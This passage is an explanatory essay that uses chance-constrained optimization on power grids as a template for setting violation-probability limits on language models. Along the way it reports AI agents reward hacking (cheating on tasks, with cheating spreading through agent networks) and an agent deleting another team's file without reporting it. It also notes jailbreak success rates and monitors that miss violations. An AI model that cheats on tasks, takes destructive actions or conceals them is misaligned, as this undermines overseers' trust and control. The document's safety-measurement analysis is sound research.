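# Chance-constrained optimization in power grids and control as a template for AI safety

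## What a chance constraint is, and what it would mean for a language model

Chance-constrained optimization is a way of choosing the best plan under uncertainty while keeping the probability of breaking a stated condition below a stated limit. Engineers have applied it to power grids, chemical plants and water supply. In 2026 several research groups wrote requirements of the same form for large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Nobody knows how to build a useful assistant that never gives a harmful answer, so the next best requirement is a limit on how often it gives one. It is less clear whether the engineers' methods will work for language models, and the answer depends largely on how the constraint is defined.

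### The grid operator's problem

A grid operator has to set the output of its power stations before knowing how hard the wind will blow. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012) describes how this is done. Every fifteen minutes to an hour, a computation called optimal power flow uses a wind forecast to choose the generator outputs that meet expected demand at the lowest cost. Between runs, automatic controls raise or lower those outputs when the wind differs from the forecast. Supply still matches demand, but the power takes different routes through the network, and some line may carry more than its rating, the largest flow at which it can operate satisfactorily. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and may short-circuit against a tree or another line. If several important lines fail this way, the failure can spread across the grid.

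One such line, used as an example throughout, is rated at 100 megawatts (MW). Its forecast flow is 80 MW, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 10 MW, so the actual flow is usually within about 10 MW of the forecast.

The *decision*, x, is whatever the operator controls, here the generator outputs. The *uncertain quantity*, ξ (the Greek letter xi), is what the operator neither controls nor yet knows, here the wind's departure from the forecast. The *constraint* is a condition on the two together, written g(x, ξ) ≤ 0. For the line, g is the flow minus 100 MW, so g is negative when there is room to spare. A *violation* is any outcome with g above zero, which on the line means an overload. The chance constraint is then

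P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

The constraint requires the condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε under decision x, where ε is the maximum allowed probability of a violation. If forecast errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the example line has about a 2.3% chance of carrying more than 100 MW, because 100 MW is two standard deviations above 80 MW. The schedule is therefore acceptable if ε is 5%, but if ε is 1% the operator must choose a different x, probably a more expensive one.

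Geng and Xie (2019), in their survey *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, point out that the resulting problem is deterministic, because each x has one violation probability and the task is to find the x with the lowest objective value whose violation probability is at most ε. They also note that most of the theory assumes ξ has a fixed distribution, which need not be known. This assumption is more of a problem for prompts than for wind.

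The idea came from an oil company's problem of scheduling heating-oil production when weather and demand were uncertain, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds studied in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958). Charnes and Cooper set out the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), and later summarized it in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) as one that "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits".

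### Why not limit the average, or forbid violations outright?

An operator could instead require that the *average* flow stay within the rating. Ordinary dispatch does roughly this when it plans for the forecast and ignores forecast error. Bienstock and colleagues tested ordinary dispatch on a model of the Bonneville Power Administration's grid in the US Pacific Northwest, with wind at 9% of supply. It left eight lines in danger of overload, two of them with a 50% chance. One would expect 50% when the forecast flow equals the rating, since the average is then within the limit but the actual flow exceeds it half the time. A chance-constrained schedule that allowed each line a 1% chance of overload left none of the eight in danger.

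Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) make the same complaint about language models in *Beyond Average Safety*. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, can damage its behaviour on safety-related prompts, and the usual defences control the average damage over a set of safety examples. In their counterexample, damage above 1 is unacceptable and the average must not exceed 0.1. A model with damage of 1.1 on 9% of the examples and none on the rest still meets the limit, because its average is 0.099.

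They conclude that controlling the mean does not guarantee reliability. This is right in practice but slightly too strong mathematically. If damage can never be negative, an average of 0.1 means that at most 10% of examples can have damage above 1. But that limit is far looser than one in a million. Even the 10% limit disappears if improvements on some examples can offset losses on others, as they can in the averages that such defences use.

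The opposite extreme is a limit that must always hold. Robust optimization, which Calafiore and Campi (2005) contrast with chance-constrained optimization in *Uncertain convex programs*, pursues this stricter demand. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe the chance constraint as a compromise with this demand, which "could be too costly or even impossible". Both problems arise on the grid. An operator can lower the line limits used in the computation until overloads cannot happen, but Bienstock and colleagues judge the resulting schedules excessively conservative. And if the errors really follow a normal curve, which has no upper end, no forecast flow is low enough to rule out an overload. The difficulty is worse for a language model. A plain model gives every possible string of text some probability, however tiny, so its violation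 probability cannot be exactly zero unless a filter checks the text before it reaches the user.

The chance constraint has a blind spot of its own: flows of 101 MW and 150 MW each count as one violation.

### Joint limits, and the difference between ε and β

Bienstock and colleagues use *individual* chance constraints, with a separate limit for each line. If a grid has a hundred lines, each with an independent 1% chance of overload, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overloaded. A *joint* chance constraint requires all the conditions to hold together with probability at least 1 − ε. Geng and Xie's companion survey, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 2)* (2019), formulates the scheduling of power stations this way, with a single probability covering both adequate supply and safe line flows. The developer of an assistant can likewise set a separate limit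 for each kind of harm or one limit for harm of any kind.

A different small number, β, is needed when the engineer does not know the distribution and works from random samples of it. Campi and Garatti give an example in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. If an engineer draws 1,650 points at random from an unknown distribution on a plane and lays the thinnest straight strip that covers them all, then with confidence of about 99.999%, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution. Here ε is 1%, the share of future points that may fall outside the strip. The confidence error β is about 0.00001, the probability that the 1,650 points were so unrepresentative that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution.

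When β is this small, *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) uses the term "practical certainty". This certainty applies to the certificate, and the next point still has up to a 1% chance of falling outside. A developer who announces 99.999% confidence in an assistant's safety tests would therefore also need to state ε to tell readers how often the assistant might misbehave.

### Two sources of chance in a language model

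The second running example is an assistant that answers 10 million requests a day, with a permitted violation probability of one in a million per request. This limit allows ten violations a day on average. If requests are independent, an assistant exactly at the limit would go a day without a violation about once in 22,000 days. The expected number of violations is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equal for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation. The expected number is one, but the chance of at least one is about 63%.

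On the example line all the chance comes from the wind. In the assistant it comes from two places, because the model's response is itself a random draw. A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt q, it computes a probability for every token that could come first, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities given the prompt and that token, the software draws again, and so on to the end of the response. The probability of a whole response y with T tokens is the product of the steps:

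P(y | q) = P(y₁ | q) × P(y₂ | q, y₁) × … × P(y_T | q, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Two people who send the same prompt can therefore get different answers, one acceptable and one not. The probability that a fixed prompt q yields a violation is its *query risk*, R(q). The figure that the assistant's limit restricts is the average of the query risk over the prompt distribution, meaning the mix of prompts that actually arrives:

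P(violation) = Σ P(q) × R(q), summed over all prompts q

Very different assistants can have the same total. Suppose every prompt has a query risk of one in a million. Violations then occur at random, and a user can do little to cause one except keep asking. Now suppose instead that one request in a million contains a particular prompt that always produces a violation, and all other prompts are safe. The total is the same, but anyone who learns the bad prompt can cause a violation every time.

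Tests that take one response per prompt can miss much of this. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training. They first used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so involves no random draw. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary traffic because all the requests sought harmful content, and a request that produces one harmful answer in 10,000 may still have a low query risk. But the results do show that a clean greedy test is no evidence of a query risk near one in a million. Query risk can also vary greatly with wording. One request to Llama-3.1-8B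 about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated query risk of about one in eight million, while a paraphrase of it had a risk of 28%.

The meaning of a probability of violation for a language model therefore depends on what was random. In Angell and colleagues' query risk, the response is random and the prompt is fixed. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead generate random prompts from a distribution they constructed, and use greedy decoding throughout, so each prompt has one response. They warn that their results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. In Entesari and Fazlyab's chance constraint, the probability is the share of examples in a safety dataset on which fine-tuning has lowered the likelihood of the desired answer too far, so it involves neither live prompts nor sampled responses.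 This is a legitimate use of the formalism, since Campi and Garatti note that the probability in a chance constraint sometimes expresses only the relative importance of different cases. The probability in the assistant's limit differs from all three because it covers live prompts and sampled responses together.

### How the terms correspond

| Term | On the line | In the assistant | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
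| Decision x | Generator outputs | Model weights, instructions, filters, sampling settings | Loose |
| Uncertain quantity ξ | Wind forecast error | The prompt that arrives and the response drawn | Loose |
| Constraint g ≤ 0 | Flow at or below 100 MW | A judge finds the response acceptable | Loose |
| Violation | Overload | Harmful response | Loose |
| Cost | Generation cost | Lost helpfulness, needless refusals | Loose |
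| Permitted probability ε | For example, 1% per line | One per million requests | Close |
| Confidence error β | Chance that the sampled wind data mislead | Chance that the sampled tests mislead | Close |

Power grids and language models match closely only in the parts of the comparison that are pure arithmetic. In the Bonneville model, the decision is how much power each of 176 generators should produce, and under the usual simplified physics the flow on each line is a linear function of those outputs. No comparable formula connects a language model's billions of weights to the harmfulness of a response.

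The constraint is also less exact for a language model. A power flow can be measured in megawatts, but a person or a model has to judge whether a response is harmful. Angell and colleagues use language models as judges, and they concede that these judges make mistakes and could fail to detect harm produced by a sufficiently capable misaligned system. A limit on the violations a judge flags is therefore slightly different from a limit on harm.

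Violations also differ in their consequences. Bienstock and colleagues justify a chance constraint partly by noting that a power line does not fail the moment it exceeds its rating. It heats gradually and is likely to trip only if the overload persists. This delay makes a small probability of overload quite tolerable. There is no such delay once a user has read dangerous instructions, so tolerating ten violations a day needs another justification, such as how little harm each one does.

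The match between wind and prompts is the loosest. The wind at a farm does not depend on the operator's schedule, but people choose their next prompt after reading the model's last answer. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) allows for this by replacing the fixed probability P in the chance constraint with P_x, a distribution that changes with the decision. Its example is a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers write to get past a model's safeguards. Attackers change their prompts once the filter is in place, so the filter has to satisfy the chance constraint for the prompts they write in response to it, which follow a different distribution from data collected before its release.

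## Writing the limit: what counts as a violation, how it is counted and how rare it must be

Before an engineer can design to a chance constraint, someone has to decide which outcomes are violations, whether to count them per hour, per event or per response, and how small ε must be. Grid and aircraft regulators have set such limits for decades. The limits are hard to compare at first, mostly because their units differ.

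### Limits in force on grids and aircraft

The best-known limit in North American power planning is "one day in ten years". Planners add capacity until the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), the expected number of days a year on which supply falls short of customers' demand, is at most 0.1. The standard counts days with a shortage, regardless of how long each shortage lasts, so a ten-minute shortage and a ten-hour shortage each count as one day. This makes it different from a limit of 2.4 hours of outage a year, which is a tenth of 24 hours. If the typical shortage lasts three hours, 0.1 days a year comes to 0.3 hours of outage a year, and a planner who aimed at 2.4 hours would allow eight times as much.

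Both readings give the same ε, because one tenth of a day is 0.027% of the days in a year and 2.4 hours is 0.027% of the hours. Quoting the percentage without its unit therefore leaves out the factor of eight between the two readings.

Texas has a newer version, which the state's utility commission adopted on August 29, 2024, to meet a requirement of state law, according to the American Public Power Association. The Texas Administrative Code allows at most one loss-of-load *event* per ten years on average, so a shortage that runs past midnight counts once. Counting events alone would treat the Texas outages of February 2021, which went on for days, the same as a half-hour shortage, so the standard also limits duration, to less than 12 hours, and magnitude. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024) explains that, under the magnitude limit, the grid operator must never have to cut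 off more load than it can safely rotate among customers by switching them off in turns.

ERCOT's explanation describes the duration limit as absolute, with the longest outage across all simulated outcomes required to be under 12 hours. But the Code attaches "a 1.00 percent exceedance tolerance", which makes the duration limit a chance constraint too. Under the Code, the grid meets the standard if ERCOT's probability-based simulation shows that it does. The grid's actual outage record would be a poor check, since a grid that exactly meets the frequency limit has a 37% chance of a decade without outages, and a grid with outages twice as frequent still has a 14% chance.

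European grid operators work to a limit counted in time. Article 157 of EU Regulation 2017/1485 requires them to hold enough reserve, meaning generation or demand ready to correct an imbalance, to cover power shortages in their area at least 99% of the time, based on historical records. The same 99% applies separately to surpluses. Reserves can therefore be too small to cover a shortage up to 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Running out of reserves does not normally cause blackouts, because neighbours on the same interconnected grid absorb the imbalance. Other articles let operators share reserves with neighbours within the limits of Article 157, but an operator that relies on shared reserves must still cope by itself when the neighbour is using them.

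Airliners have a much stricter limit. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), each catastrophic failure condition, typically one that would cause the loss of the aircraft with many deaths, must have an average probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that all five industries they surveyed, from nuclear power to finance, similarly combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the rest, so a chance constraint alone covers only part of what these industries do.

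### Converting one limit into another

Regulators derived the aviation figure from the historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of the accidents due to failures of the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a number that EASA's guidance describes as arbitrary, and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

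This division relies on the *union bound*. For any failures A₁ to A_m,

P(at least one happens) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_m)

The sum of the individual failure probabilities is never less than the probability of at least one failure, because it counts an outcome twice if two failures happen together. This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. Keeping the probability of each of the m failures below ε/m therefore keeps the probability of at least one failure below ε.

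Suppose a grid has a hundred lines like the example line, and its operator wants at most a 1% chance that any of them overloads. Splitting that 1% equally allows each line a 0.01% chance. With normally distributed errors, a 1% limit permits a forecast flow of 76.7 MW, while a 0.01% limit permits only 62.8 MW, so the joint guarantee reduces planned flow by about 14 MW on every line. If the lines fail independently, nearly all of that reduction is necessary. But if the same gust overloads all hundred lines at once, 1% per line would have been enough, and the operator has reduced the flow unnecessarily. At the other extreme, the union bound is exact when failures cannot coincide. A European control area cannot have a shortage and a surplus of power at the same moment, so its two allowances of 1% add up to exactly 2% of the time.

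For repeated trials with the same probability p, there is a more precise formula. The chance that one response is acceptable is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent responses are all acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one violation in n responses) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the example assistant.

| Unit | Responses | Chance of a violation if p is one in a million | Value of p needed for a 1% chance |
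|---|---|---|---|
| One agent task with 1,000 responses | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| One user, 20 requests a day for a year | 7,300 | 0.7% | 1 in 730,000 |
| The whole service for an hour | 417,000 | 34% | 1 in 41 million |
| The whole service for a day | 10 million | 99.995% | 1 in 1 billion |

So a user and a regulator can reasonably disagree about whether the same p is small. If the regulator applied the Texas frequency and allowed the whole service one violation in ten years, p would have to be about one in 37 billion.

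The formula assumes that violations are independent, which is false when, for example, AI agents copy each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The expected number of violations is n × p whether or not they are independent. But when violations cluster, the service has more days without any than the formula predicts, and more violations on the days when they do occur.

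### Where the number comes from

Economists have a method for choosing a grid's limit. The *value of lost load* is the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they wanted and did not get. One more megawatt of capacity prevents one megawatt-hour of loss in every hour of shortage, so it is worth building as long as

hours of shortage per year × value of lost load > yearly cost of one megawatt

The best limit is the number of hours a year at which the cost of adding capacity equals the cost of the outages it would prevent. Britain's government set its standard this way in 2013. It divided a capacity cost of about £47,000 per megawatt per year by a value of lost load of about £17,000 per megawatt-hour, which gives 2.8 hours, and rounded up to three hours a year. With the same capacity cost, a limit of 0.3 hours a year would make sense only if a lost megawatt-hour cost customers about £157,000,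 so the American one-in-ten standard looks expensive. That standard is older than the calculation and remains in use largely by convention, as do the 1% and 5% limits in many academic papers.

A developer could reason about a filter in the same way. Suppose making the filter slightly stricter blocks 10,000 more harmless requests for each extra violation it stops, and each needless refusal costs a user ten cents' worth of trouble. The change is worthwhile if a violation does more than $1,000 of harm, which is true of real help with a biological weapon but not of an insulting answer. A single ε for "harm of any kind" is therefore hard to defend. It makes more sense to set a separate limit for each kind of harm, as long as someone adds the limits up.

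Safety regulators often start from a tolerable risk to a person instead. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. To use such a rule, an AI developer would have to know how many violations it takes to cause a death, and for most kinds of harm nobody has a good estimate.

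### What AI developers have committed to

The leading AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, their policies for identifying, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, and notes that legislators now use the frameworks as a point of reference. Most of the thresholds in the frameworks describe capabilities in words. For example, *Quantitative AI risk assessment* quotes an OpenAI threshold that a model meets if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still organizes its assessments by "High" and "Critical" levels of capability.

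A capability level does not include a violation probability, ε. Knowing it is like knowing how hard the wind can blow but not how often the line will overload. Touzet and colleagues make this point by treating capabilities as a source of risk and a capability score as an input to a risk model, which should output a likelihood and an amount of harm.

Some developers also measure risk against a baseline that moves, whereas a power line's rating does not go up when a neighbouring utility overloads its lines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies increasingly assess marginal risk, meaning how much risk their model adds to some baseline, and that a few have begun to use competitors' models as the baseline. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible idea. But when the baseline is a competitor's model, one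 company's lapse can make the next company's model look acceptable, and total risk can rise while every developer stays within its own limit.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. Its signatories agree to model systemic risks and estimate their probability and severity. But they may express the estimates in words, as scores or as numbers, and they define their own tiers of acceptable risk, mainly in terms of capabilities. Two signatories can therefore both comply fully even if the probabilities they permit differ by a factor of a thousand, or if they don't state any.

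Several researchers want numerical risk thresholds. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that people interpret verbal thresholds differently, that such thresholds are hard to test, and that companies can easily revise them once they become inconvenient. Touzet and colleagues outline one arrangement, roughly like the way Texas checks its grid, in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with tolerance thresholds set in advance.

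The main objection is that the numbers would be made up. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* bases its argument on reference classes, the sets of past cases that forecasters use to get a base rate. For car accidents, choosing different past data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is much less clear for geopolitical events, though the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends using broad classes for them. The essay finds no reference class for human extinction caused by AI that is good enough to support policy.

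This objection is convincing for one-off catastrophes but much weaker for violations per response, because an assistant that answers 10 million requests a day quickly produces its own reference class. Texas is also a limited precedent for catastrophic AI risk, because ERCOT can base its simulation on long records of weather, demand and power-station failures, and developers have no similar records for AI-assisted attacks. It would be reasonable to set numerical limits now on whatever a developer can count, and to treat a figure for catastrophe as a model output, useful mainly for comparing designs. Even where violations can be counted, a low rate may still include a response that causes serious harm.

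### Measured rates with no limit attached

Violation rates are now easy to find. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes test results for dozens of models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents reward hack, meaning that they cheat to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

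The tracker's main page labels these scores "lower is better" but gives no pass mark, so readers have to choose their own limit. A rate of 0.8% may be fine for a coding agent whose work a person reviews. But an agent that completes a thousand unsupervised tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day if it cheated as often on real tasks as on the test. A limit would also be hard to enforce because the estimates are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it's unclear whether that model meets a limit of 5%.

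Gray Swan uses a different unit for misuse, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. Attackers do not stop after one attempt, and if attempts were independent, 50 of them at 1.4% would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success.

The company's own figures from public red-teaming, in which volunteers compete to break models, give reason to distrust that conversion. In total, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people (26%) did. Many of the others probably gave up early, and some attackers are far better than others, so a single rate per attempt cannot describe them all.

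### The judge

All these rates depend on how someone defines cheating. In one case Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A strict judge would call that a violation, but a lenient one might call it carelessness.

A power-flow meter also makes errors, but they are harmless for this purpose. If its reading may be off by 1 MW, it can misclassify only flows within 1 MW of the 100 MW limit. A judge of text can misclassify any response, which matters a great deal when violations are rare.

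Suppose an assistant's true violation rate is one per 100,000 responses, and its judge flags 90% of real violations (its *sensitivity*) and 0.1% of acceptable responses (its *false-positive rate*). In 100,000 responses, the judge flags an average of 0.9 real violations and about 100 acceptable responses. More than 99% of its flags are therefore false, and the measured violation rate is about 100 times the true one.

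With true rate p, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the general relation is

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Even a perfect assistant, with p equal to zero, would show a rate of 0.1% under this judge, so no amount of safety training could bring the raw figure down to one in a million. The developer can subtract the false positives by solving the equation for p, but only if they know f very precisely. If f is actually 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the difference is as large as the entire violation rate.

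People can check the flags instead. At 10 million requests a day and one violation per million, this judge would send them about 9 real violations and 10,000 false alarms daily, which would take 500 hours to check at three minutes each. A second automatic judge would be cheaper. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 89% of the responses flagged by both judges in the original example would be real violations. However, two language models with similar training are likely to misjudge the same responses, so the actual gain would be smaller.

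Neither remedy recovers the violations that the first judge missed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, faced this problem when it measured how often models cheat in its evaluations. It used a language model as the monitor and revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives. It then tested the monitor on cases of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some, the institute presents its rates as lower bounds, but a safety limit needs an upper bound on the violation rate.

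### A certificate for the judge

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tune guardrail models, which are language models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, on new safety data. They bound the probability that a fine-tuned model misclassifies a new prompt and response, with a confidence error β of 5%. They also bound the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the probability the model assigns and the correct answer, because many systems block a response only when that probability passes a threshold.

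A developer would normally measure a judge's errors on labelled examples kept out of training. Lamb and colleagues use the same examples for training and for the certificate, which helps when labels are scarce, but the judge may have memorized them. PAC-Bayes theory, the branch of statistics behind the certificate, accounts for this by making the certificate looser for more complex judges. Lamb and colleagues therefore compress the fine-tuning changes into as few bits as they can. Changes that fit in 80 bits can produce at most 2⁸⁰ different judges. Each has a small chance of looking much better on the sample than it is, and a version of the union bound adds up those chances. A shorter description allows fewer possible judges, which makes the certificate tighter.

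The formula is simplest for a judge that makes no mistakes on n examples. Its certified error is then

1 − e^(−C/n), where C ≈ (bits in the description) × ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n)) / β)

The description here includes a few extra bits that mark its length. For an 80-bit change, the shortest described for an 8-billion-parameter guardrail, a perfect score on the smallest of the four datasets (792 examples) certifies an error of at most 8.4%, and a perfect score on the largest (300,567 examples) certifies an error of at most 0.024%.

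Real judges make mistakes. On the largest dataset, BeaverTails, the best method gave certified error rates between 16.9% and 22.6%. Standard fine-tuning with a method called LoRA, whose changes took at least 800,000 bits to describe, gave a certified error rate of 100%, which guarantees nothing. But the compact judges' test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

These are good results for learning theory, where bounds on large models are often empty, but they are a long way from what the assistant needs. Every violation either triggers a flag or slips past the judge, and a slip is an error, so

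P(violation) ≤ P(flag) + P(judge is wrong)

With 16.9% in the last term, the bound can never show that violations are rarer than about one in six.

Overall error is also the wrong quantity to bound when violations are rare, so a developer would need separate bounds for missed violations and for false alarms. In the earlier example, the judge with 90% sensitivity is wrong about 0.1% of the time, almost always through false alarms. A judge that never flags anything is wrong only 0.001% of the time, so it would get a better certificate despite missing every violation.

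The certificate also holds only if the labels are correct and the examples are independent draws from the distribution the judge will face in use. That distribution may include adversarial prompts and long conversations. But the model that writes the responses, its sampling settings, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the mix of incoming prompts must all stay the same, because the guarantee from Lamb and colleagues does not cover changes in them. A developer can keep all of these fixed except the mix of prompts, which depends on what people ask.

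## Naming the inputs over which the probability is taken

Even a precise limit on violations means little without specifying which inputs it covers. The example line's 2.3% chance of overload assumes forecast errors with a standard deviation of 10 MW. In a calm month, with a standard deviation of 5 MW, the same schedule has a 0.003% chance of overload. In a stormy month, with a standard deviation of 15 MW, the chance is 9%.

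### How grid engineers build a distribution

Engineers start by subtracting the forecast wind output from the actual output for each hour on record, so three years of data give about 26,000 errors. Forecasts made a day ahead are less accurate than those made an hour ahead, so engineers sort the errors by how far ahead the forecast was made. They then fit a probability distribution to the errors or sample from them directly.

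Demand and power-station failures need records too. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by the US energy regulator and the body that sets North American reliability standards, describes how grid operators prepared for that winter. They used past peaks and weather to make a "50/50" forecast of peak demand, which the actual peak has an even chance of exceeding. Many also made a "90/10" forecast, which the peak has a 10% chance of exceeding. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, estimated power-station outages by averaging those on the peak-demand days of the previous five years, and used the worst of the five years as its pessimistic case.

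Some distributions have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve with the same standard deviation. Suppose the errors on the example line follow a standard heavy-tailed curve, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same 10 MW. The chance of a flow above 100 MW is then 2.0%, slightly less than under the normal curve, but the chance of a flow above 120 MW is 0.3%, about a hundred times the normal figure. The heavy tail hardly matters if ε is 2%. If ε is 0.01%, a forecast flow of up to 62.8 MW is allowed under the normal curve, but no positive flow is allowed under the heavy-tailed one. A year of hourly records would be enough to tell these two curves apart. An ε of one in a million is much harder to check, because errors that rare occur in about one hour per century.

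Dependence causes just as much trouble. If n wind farms each have a forecast error with standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then

variance of the total error = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

If the errors at 100 farms each have a standard deviation of 1 MW and are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of 10 MW. A correlation of 0.1 between every pair of errors raises it to 33 MW.

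### Texas, February 2021

For the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT assessed a case with a 90/10 peak demand of 67,208 MW and 13,953 MW of outages, which it described as the 95th percentile. It found it would still have 1,352 MW to spare. In the storm, according to FERC and NERC, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days, including plants that were already out of service. ERCOT had to cut off as much as 20,000 MW of load. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages.

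Independent failures could not have produced an outage of 34,000 MW. If a fleet has 400 power stations of 200 MW each, and each independently has a 10% chance of being out, the average outage is 8,000 MW, close to the 8,616 MW that ERCOT assumed for a typical winter peak. The standard deviation is 1,200 MW, so 34,000 MW is more than 21 standard deviations above the average and practically impossible. But if severe cold raises every station's chance of failure to 40%, the *average* outage is 32,000 MW.

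Across Texas and the neighbouring south-central states, freezing caused 44% of the outages, output reductions and failed starts. Fuel problems, mostly natural gas shortages, caused another 31%. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January average, partly because wells froze and partly because gas facilities lost electricity. The reduced gas supply caused more power-station outages, while the same cold increased demand for heating.

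ERCOT had considered most of these problems, but not all at once. One scenario combined extreme demand with extreme outages, and another had very little wind. FERC and NERC point out that a scenario with all three would have shown a shortfall of 3,927 MW.

FERC notes in its slides on the storm that 1983 was colder than 2021 on multiple counts, but ERCOT based its figure for typical outages on just three previous winters. A longer temperature record would have helped only partly, because 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures *above* the minimum that the station's owner said it was designed for. An operator who knew the exact distribution of temperatures and believed the owners' stated minimums would still have badly underestimated the outages.

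### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely, although the first losses of generation were not especially large. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, lists three major disconnections in south-west Spain within about 20 seconds, of 355, 727 and 928 MW, or 2,010 MW in total. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry, judged that reserves before the event were sufficient for a loss of 2,000 MW. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the operators' calculations had shown all morning that the grid was "N-1 secure", meaning that it could survive the loss of any single component.

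Reserves correct an imbalance in *active* power, which runs motors and heaters. Voltage depends largely on *reactive* power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network in each cycle and does no net work. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When some of the generators absorbing it disconnected, the voltage rose, other generators disconnected to avoid damage, and the voltage rose further. Automatic load shedding, a last defence against a shortage of active power, activated but could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage because it leaves lines more lightly loaded.

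The mechanism therefore lay outside the usual reserve models. An operator could have met the European 99% reserve requirement, or a far stricter one, and still had this blackout. In the chance constraint, g measured the shortage of active power but not voltage, and ξ left out the possibility that generators would fail to control voltage as expected. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) acknowledges that the Spanish grid operator's daily calculations always assumed that every generator complied with the rules. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, and ENTSO-E found a wider set of causes, including that most of the renewable generators did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed and that operators had to switch some voltage-control equipment by hand, which took too long.

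The problem could still have been foreseen. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by a British energy research centre, describes high voltages and oscillations as long-established challenges. Red Eléctrica had already identified the gap in the rules for renewable generators and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. Better statistics on forecast errors would have made no difference, because the engineers needed a different list of things that could go wrong.

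### Prompts have no complete list

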